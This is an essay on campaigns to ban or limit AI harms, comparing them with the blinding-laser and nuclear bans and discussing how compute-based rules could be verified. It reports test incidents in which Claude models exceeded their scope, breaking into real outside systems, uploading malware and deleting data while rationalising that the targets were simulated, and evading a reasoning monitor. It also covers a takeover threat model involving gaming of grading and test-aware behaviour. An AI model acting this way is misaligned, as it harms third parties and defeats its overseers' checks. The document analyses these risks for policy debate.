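Companies still dispute the link between the conversation and the death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript can't show what a child would have done without the chatbot. But legislators don't have to settle whether a chatbot caused a death to decide that chatbots should never discuss suicide with children in this way.

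#### Help with weapons

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The attack caused bodily harm to innocent people, but people built bombs long before chatbots existed, so it is hard to say that the bombing depended on AI.

The greater fear is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. In a test of practical virology published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

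Models have improved greatly since then. However, an attacker would also have to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the result, and could fail at any of these steps. An attack could have millions of victims, but there are no survivors yet whom campaigners could introduce to people.

#### Cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks have happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

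The immediate victims of such attacks are companies and government agencies, which lose data. An attack that disabled a hospital or a power grid could physically hurt someone, but the causal chain would then be one step longer. Companies are also reluctant to disclose breaches, so the public seldom sees a recognisable victim.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Loss of control means that an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked for and people cannot easily stop it. For years the evidence for this danger came mostly from theory and staged experiments, but in 2026 models broke into real systems during tests.

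On 30 July, after checking 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In all four, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an error in the test set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's later assessment describes what each model did:

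| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
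| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, then recognised the mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, for "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue) and "recklessness" (being willing to risk harm to complete a task).

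The best evidence for this came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident. When researchers made it more obvious that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. One type of automated monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

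There are also reasons not to read too much into the incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The models had been told to hack something and were running without the safeguards used in its public products. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had goals of their own. The company was investigating itself, although it has given METR, the outside evaluation group, access to the transcripts and to staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test where evaluators had deliberately given it internet access.

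Nobody was physically hurt in these cases, and the public does not know most of the victims' names. The incidents do establish that a model can go on harming outsiders to finish a task, which is one step in the campaigners' argument. But overpowering a government would take far more than deleting a company's records, and experts disagree about whether the remaining steps are realistic.

### Two demands and the laws they produced

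If clear harm matters, rules to protect children from chatbots should become law sooner than limits on superintelligence. They have:

| Demand | Starting point | First bill | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect minors from companion chatbots | Megan Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California, January 2025 | California law signed in October 2025 |
| Make frontier developers publish and follow safety policies | One-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023 | California, February 2024 (vetoed) | California law signed in September 2025 |
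| Prohibit superintelligence | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Congress, September 2026 | No law |

California's governor signed SB 243, the state's chatbot law, less than a year after the first lawsuit. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, partly because nobody can sue over injuries from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

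Companies also responded quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls within two weeks of the Senate hearing, and Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Both faced lawsuits as well as criticism, so moral pressure was not their only reason. No developer has stopped pursuing superintelligence because of the campaign against it.

The difference also depends on how much a rule would restrict companies, not just on how clear the harm is. A break reminder costs a company almost nothing, while a ban on superintelligence would end a project that several of the world's richest companies are pursuing. On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might end up keeping minors from using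 such tools at all. The bereaved parents were just as persuasive in both cases, but Newsom rejected the bill that would have restricted companies more.

### The dispute over catastrophic risk

#### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by takeover he meant a world in which AI systems make the important decisions and people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers the chance "something like a coin flip".

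Christiano has also given estimates for shorter periods. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The second figure is higher because a system that could overthrow a government might not try.

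Part of his argument, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as being helpful, and that models are learning to game the grading. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. AI systems are also doing more of the work of building their successors, so developers could soon depend on systems whose aims they have misjudged. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

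Christiano also thinks a takeover could be hard to recognise while it was happening. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he describes an AI system recruiting human allies and setting people with different goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the system down, an ordinary person might not know whether AI, the technology companies or the government was to blame. If he is right, campaigners cannot count on a disaster to make the harm clear, because people could still be arguing about its cause when it was too late to act.

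#### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same week, also expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than the technology will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

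They take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously but doubt that current tests measure it well. Most of these tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has advanced fastest on those. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They prioritise resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and call it the most neglected defence.

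Their argument about institutions works better for benefits than for harms, because a new drug needs a regulator's approval and a cyberattack does not. Mythos 5 got malicious software onto 15 systems without anyone agreeing to adopt a new technology. But good security and backups, which also depend on institutions, limit what an attacker can do. Much of the disagreement with Christiano is therefore about whether a hostile AI system would need people's cooperation to gain power, and whether it could get that cooperation by deceiving them.

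#### Whether distant risks displace present ones

Other critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives, because the result outweighs any present injustice. They add that the probabilities are personal judgments, not based on any record of similar events. In their view, the focus on catastrophe is convenient for companies because it does not threaten their current business.

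Their point about probabilities applies to Christiano, since nobody can check a "coin flip" against past AI takeovers. But their point about future lives doesn't, because he is talking about the next three years and told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Someone who cares only about people alive today would have reason to act if Christiano were even roughly right.

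Newsom signed California's frontier safety law and its chatbot law two weeks apart, which is also some evidence that one concern does not displace the other. Displacement may still occur in philanthropy. Loi and colleagues note that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, which left that much less for research on discrimination or working conditions.

Some sceptics reject the idea of superintelligence more completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. But an idea's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true, and most governments once dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction too.

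On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord, so he evidently considered some AI risks real. Still, his remark shows that the harm from frontier AI is far less clear than landmine injuries were. The leader of the country with the most advanced AI companies could publicly deny it, and there were no hospital records to prove him wrong.

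### A ban that came before most of the harm

The ban on blinding laser weapons suggests that campaigners do not always have to wait for victims. Governments adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, before any army had widely deployed such weapons. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research and those who warned about mirror bacteria also acted early, but they mainly addressed other scientists, while the laser campaign had to persuade armies.

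#### Who pressed for it

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, without success. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, explains that a few interested states opposed the proposal and nearly all the others thought the weapons were science fiction. She took part in the campaign as a Red Cross lawyer, so her account is first-hand but not neutral.

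To establish the facts, the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on lasers, eye injuries, the psychology of sudden blindness and the law. Supporters of the weapons argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so experts at one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. In 1994 the Red Cross summarised the findings in an eight-page brochure, whose cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War linked the new demand to a horror that everyone recognised.

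Veterans' groups, medical associations and the World Blind Union joined the appeal. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, some of which had already produced prototypes. American forces had taken two of these weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but had not used them.

#### What evidence existed

There was a little evidence from the battlefield. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through a rangefinder and instantly went blind. The Red Cross described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) mentions at least two American laser injuries in that war. These reports make it hard to accept the Red Cross's later statement that governments had outlawed the weapon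 "before being deployed on the battlefield" (reproduced in *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, Acronym Institute, 1998). Peters, who worked for Human Rights Watch, says more cautiously that the ban came before widescale deployment.

Advertising and procurement did more to convince governments than these few injuries. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair and promised in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The United States was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says these developments ended the indifference of ministries that had thought such weapons were far off or might never come.

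#### Why military powers agreed

At the final preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers, and only the United States still openly opposed any ban. Its military lawyers considered deliberate blinding lawful. On 31 August the US Army ordered its first batch of laser rifles under a $275 million programme. The next day the Defense Department announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, and on 5 October it cancelled the rifle programme.

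Congress was one reason for this reversal. Patrick Leahy, the senator behind the landmine export ban, had pressed the administration with two colleagues, and 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter in July. Self-interest was probably at least as important. The weapons were small and likely to spread, and American forces depended heavily on binoculars and other optical equipment. The Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could deny its troops "the ability to look directly toward the enemy". The United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one, so it gave up little that its soldiers were using.

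The ban also let armies keep laser rangefinders and targeting systems, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well, but others objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them, so the ban covers only use and transfer. Its definition of the forbidden weapon closely follows the Pentagon's new policy. Soon afterwards an army lawyer argued that the text prohibited only mass blinding, but Defense Secretary William Perry rejected that reading.

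#### How far the precedent reaches

The laser ban shows that governments sometimes prohibit something before it has caused suffering on a large scale, which answers the simplest objection to the campaign against superintelligence. It also suggests that the campaign could use the AI incidents of 2026 as evidence. Like the Norinco leaflet, they showed that something officials could dismiss as fiction had been built and could cause damage.

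But the harm from lasers was clearer than the harm from superintelligence. An eye specialist explained at the negotiations in Vienna what a laser does to the retina, and the delegates argued about how to measure blindness, not about whether it would occur. Christiano can describe how a takeover might happen, but other serious researchers doubt several of the steps, and no experiment can safely test the whole sequence. Sweden waited twenty-two years for its ban even though the injury was undisputed and few armies badly wanted the weapon, while Christiano's warning covers three years.

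## Whether violators can be identified

A company that trained a forbidden AI model could keep it on its own computers and tell nobody, whereas a landmine stays in the ground where others can find it. To put pressure on such a company, campaigners need a clear rule, a way to find out that the company broke it, and a reason to think that publicizing the violation will change the company's behavior. Past campaigns often lacked one of these. Infant formula campaigners knew which companies were advertising to mothers, yet spent decades trying to stop them. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but He Jiankui had already done so when he announced the birth of twins.

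### What would count as a breach

The Statement on Superintelligence asks governments to prohibit an outcome, the creation of AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This kind of ban matches the campaigners' fear most directly, and no developer could get around it by training a model in some unusual way. But nobody could prove a breach until the system existed, and by then, if the campaigners are right about the danger, it might be too late to punish anyone. A court would also need a test for whether a system had reached that level, and the company could point to any task its model still did badly.

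#### Capabilities

A ban on a particular capability would allow governments to act earlier. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave examples of such bans but left the choice of lines open, and one critic complained that the call was therefore in effect a request for good AI governance. The critic thought a red line should have a recognisable trigger, followed by drastic action, while the organisers' examples only described bad things AI might do. Models improve gradually at tests of self-replication, for instance, and no score is an obvious place to stop. The critic invented some deliberately terrible red lines, including a ban on AI that takes water from communities short of it, and saw no difference in kind between these and the organisers' examples.

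One of the organisers replied that putting a specific line in the text would probably have ended the project. Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and some versions seemed worse than nothing. The organiser also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still be useful. Safety regulators for aircraft and nuclear plants set an acceptable chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower. A treaty on AI could leave such numbers to a technical body that updates them.

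This is a reasonable account of how treaties get written, but the critic is still right that until somebody chooses the numbers, no developer can break the rule and campaigners have nobody to name. Aviation regulators can also estimate risk from decades of crashes, but no such record exists for AI systems that escape human control.

Even a written capability threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has one for the automation of AI research, and the company revised that threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR saw a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. If a company and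 an evaluator with unusually good access can disagree about this, an outside campaigner has little chance of proving a breach.

The two organisations had a more basic disagreement in the spring. Anthropic had argued, partly from an internal survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model carried very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields.

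#### A computing line that drifts

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to measure. The developer pays for every operation, and an inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations for this reason. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

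Suppose a capability needs C₀ operations today and algorithms become g times more efficient every year. After t years, the same capability needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put g at about six. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an older estimate of three. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the two rates give:

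| Time from now | Operations needed, sixfold improvement a year | Operations needed, threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations next year using a sixth of the computing, and stay well below the legal threshold. Legislators would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep covering models of the same capability, and each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rule. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

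The 10^26 threshold may already miss many of the models it was meant to cover. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, although the company's strongest ones may have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said a rule based on 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

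OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and each would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after only the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

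### Finding out that it happened

Campaigners have a large advantage in identifying violators, because only a handful of well-known organisations train frontier models, and they need thousands of expensive chips to do it. By contrast, dozens of armies and rebel groups used landmines, and some left no record of where they had put them.

But knowing where a developer is located doesn't show outsiders what it is doing. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company has not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude that customers can use. The public saw the August model's results in December, and only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their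 public ones, and that the more powerful models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Anyone could see a breach of a ban on releasing such models. A ban on building them, which campaigners against superintelligence want, would be much harder to monitor. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These would be useful warning signs, but the company would still be doing the measuring.

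The break-ins of 2026 show how breaches now come to light. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a batch of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the batch in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and that it contained the fourth incident, from January. Preparing for outside scrutiny thus led the company to find a breach it had overlooked for about seven months.

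In another case, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

#### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR has probably seen more of the leading developers than any other private evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's work shows that an outsider can learn a lot about developers, but much of what it learns stays secret.

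In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capability provides less reassurance as models improve, and Anthropic had at least two newer models by the time the review appeared.

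The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic had already begun to offer more access and independence. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space, and that Anthropic had no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

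Better access did not mean that the public saw more. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of the exercise, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

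*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should ask for as little trust as possible. Cotra, who works with METR, says companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, so hiring auditors to check them is premature. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outsiders could then tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the companies, and rival companies could copy safety methods that worked. Moral authorities need this evidence even more than regulators do, because a regulator may be able to demand whatever was redacted, while a pope or an academy of sciences can only repeat METR's conclusion without it.

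#### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees are often the first to know about a breach, as they seem to have been before the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

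Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company that opens its systems to an evaluator still has secrets to protect, and a well-meaning employee could reveal too much. But the effect on colleagues may be the same whoever is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who has watched this dispute will probably hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and evaluators depend on those answers to learn where to look.

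#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model in private. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model led open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so an ability that only three companies control today could soon be available to thousands of unknown users. Campaigners could still criticise Moonshot for publishing a model, but they might never identify anyone who removed its safeguards and misused it.

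### How a treaty could check

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to prevent superintelligence for now, have drafted an agreement that does not rely on companies' honesty. They assume that the United States and China would lead it and would each suspect the other of cheating. Their plan therefore concentrates on chips, which are harder to hide than software:

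1. The members set two lines. They ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no permission.
2. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate the AI chips that already exist, using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.
3. Owners of large numbers of chips keep them in monitored facilities. Elsewhere, nobody may gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
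4. Governments track new chips from the few companies that make them, to prevent smuggling.
5. Inspectors with physical access to the chips determine whether they are running existing models or training new ones. In the permitted medium-sized runs, they also check that developers use only approved methods. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some inspections.
6. Governments restrict research that would make training more efficient or undermine the inspections. They check this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

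These steps are meant to expose secret violations. If a country defied the agreement openly, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

The draft restricts research as well as chips because better algorithms would make small hidden clusters more dangerous. By a rough calculation, sixteen H100s, each doing about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the banned level, so a small hidden cluster poses little danger today. But if algorithms became six times more efficient each year, in two years the same cluster would need only about six weeks to train a model equivalent to one trained with 10^24 operations today. Inspectors would then have to search for chips in ordinary offices, and eventually for consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly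 possible nor morally desirable.

The draft is far stricter than any existing law. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model that used about 4 × 10^24 operations. Kaplan's disclosure does not undermine the draft, because 10^26 is a hundred times the draft's upper limit. But it suggests that useful models need less computing than many people assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous.

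Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. A new way of building AI might need much less computing, and a country that left the agreement could quickly start using its existing chips again. They admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. Weapons inspectors accept comparable trade-offs, but the landmine and laser campaigners avoided most of them by settling for bans with little or no inspection.

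No church or campaign group could take steps like these on its own authority. But a treaty could give an independent body a right of entry, as the 1949 Geneva Conventions did for Red Cross delegates visiting prisoner-of-war camps.

### Whether naming a violator changes its conduct

Even if campaigners caught a developer breaking a clear rule, public criticism might not change its behavior. The largest body of evidence on the effects of public criticism concerns governments that abuse human rights, and the findings are mixed.

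The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 in *Sticks and Stones* (2008). She recorded when the UN Commission on Human Rights, Amnesty International and the Western news media criticised a government, and what that government did next. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, but they rarely stopped killing and torturing people, and some did more of it. She suggests that some governments could not control their own police and soldiers. Others seem to have used violence to offset their concessions, for example by holding an election but terrorising the opposition.

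Later studies found more benefit. Amanda Murdie and David Davis examined criticism by more than 400 human rights organisations between 1992 and 2004. The governments these groups targeted improved only when the groups also had a presence inside the country or when other governments and organisations added pressure. Matthew Krain found that genocides and political mass killings from 1976 to 2008 became less severe after Amnesty, the UN commission or the Western media condemned them. The studies cover different abuses and different critics, so they may all be right. But critics pay most attention to governments that are already behaving badly or getting worse, and statistics can only partly correct for this in any of the studies.

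The offsetting that Hafner-Burton found could also happen in AI. A criticised developer could publish a longer safety policy while speeding up internal research that outsiders cannot see.

#### Companies

The evidence on companies is more encouraging. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied American workplace safety. From 2009, the federal safety agency issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson compared employers near workplaces fined just above the cutoff with employers near otherwise similar workplaces fined just below it. After a press release, other employers in the same industry and area broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

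Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia in the 1990s, whose targets included Nike, led to large wage increases at the factories concerned. Profits and investment fell and some smaller plants closed, but the researchers found no significant loss of jobs overall.

Johnson thinks employers complied mainly because they feared how their workers would respond. If so, frontier developers may be unusually exposed to this pressure, because they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find other work. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that he was leaving to join METR. A few departures will not stop a company, but losing a whole team mid-project might.

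The safety agency's press releases also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. An inspector had visited the site, found violations of a written legal standard and proposed a fine, so the employer had little room to argue. When PauseAI and British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, no inspector had investigated, and Google said it had kept its commitments. Publicly naming AI developers is likely to work much better once someone other than the accuser has defined the breach and proved it.

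Until then, criticism will fall most heavily on the companies that disclose most. Much of the public evidence about misbehaving models and weak monitoring comes from Anthropic's own reports or from evaluators it let in, while a developer that published nothing would give critics little evidence to use. Similarly, Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 2013 that a country's human rights record can seem to get worse merely because monitors have learned more about it. State laws now help by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents, but those requirements don't cover most of what METR saw inside Anthropic. If campaigners treat every voluntary admission as a scandal, developers will have good reason to disclose less.

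## Which governments could champion limits, and which can block them

A government would have to send any inspector who could prove that an AI developer had broken a rule. Campaigners also need a government to champion the norm and recruit other countries, and they need the support of critical states, those on which the norm's success depends. In the landmine campaign, Canada was the champion, although it was not a major user or seller of mines, and Britain was a critical state.

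A government that can block limits seldom champions them, because it usually has the most to give up. A country with little to lose can champion them more easily, but it sets a less impressive example. Britain was an exception with the slave trade, because it had been the largest carrier of slaves in the decades before it set out to stop the trade.

A campaign with champions but no critical states can keep gaining members without changing the conduct it objects to. This has happened to the campaigns against nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, though both have won majorities.

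### The nuclear ban treaty

Campaigners for a nuclear ban borrowed their method from the landmine campaign. They set aside arguments about deterrence and asked governments to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people. Norway hosted the first conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 governments took part. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers stayed away. UNIDIR's *After Oslo* (2023) records their main complaint, that such meetings diverted attention from practical steps to reduce arsenals.

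*Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (Reif, 2015) reports that attendance grew to 146 governments in Mexico in February 2014 and 158 in Vienna that December. The United States and Britain went to Vienna, but nine days after the meeting a senior American official said her country "cannot and will not support" a ban treaty. Australia, an American ally, argued that disarmament depended on "engaging, not alienating" the states that would have to disarm. It was in effect arguing that a norm needs the states most critical to its success from the start.

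The Holy See hardened its position at the Vienna conference. It had tolerated a minimal nuclear deterrent as a temporary measure, but its representative now said that relying on deterrence had made the world less secure. The Holy See signed and ratified the ban treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2017, but no nuclear-armed government followed. Moral authorities also disagree about nuclear weapons. Cusimano Love (2026) notes in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* that the Russian Orthodox Church blesses the bombs on which Russia's deterrent depends.

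In December 2016 the UN General Assembly authorised negotiations that no single country could veto. On 7 July 2017, after four weeks of talks, 122 governments voted to adopt the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that no nuclear-armed state took part and that the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, was absent. The United States, Britain and France said on the day the treaty was adopted that it would not lead to the elimination of "a single nuclear weapon".

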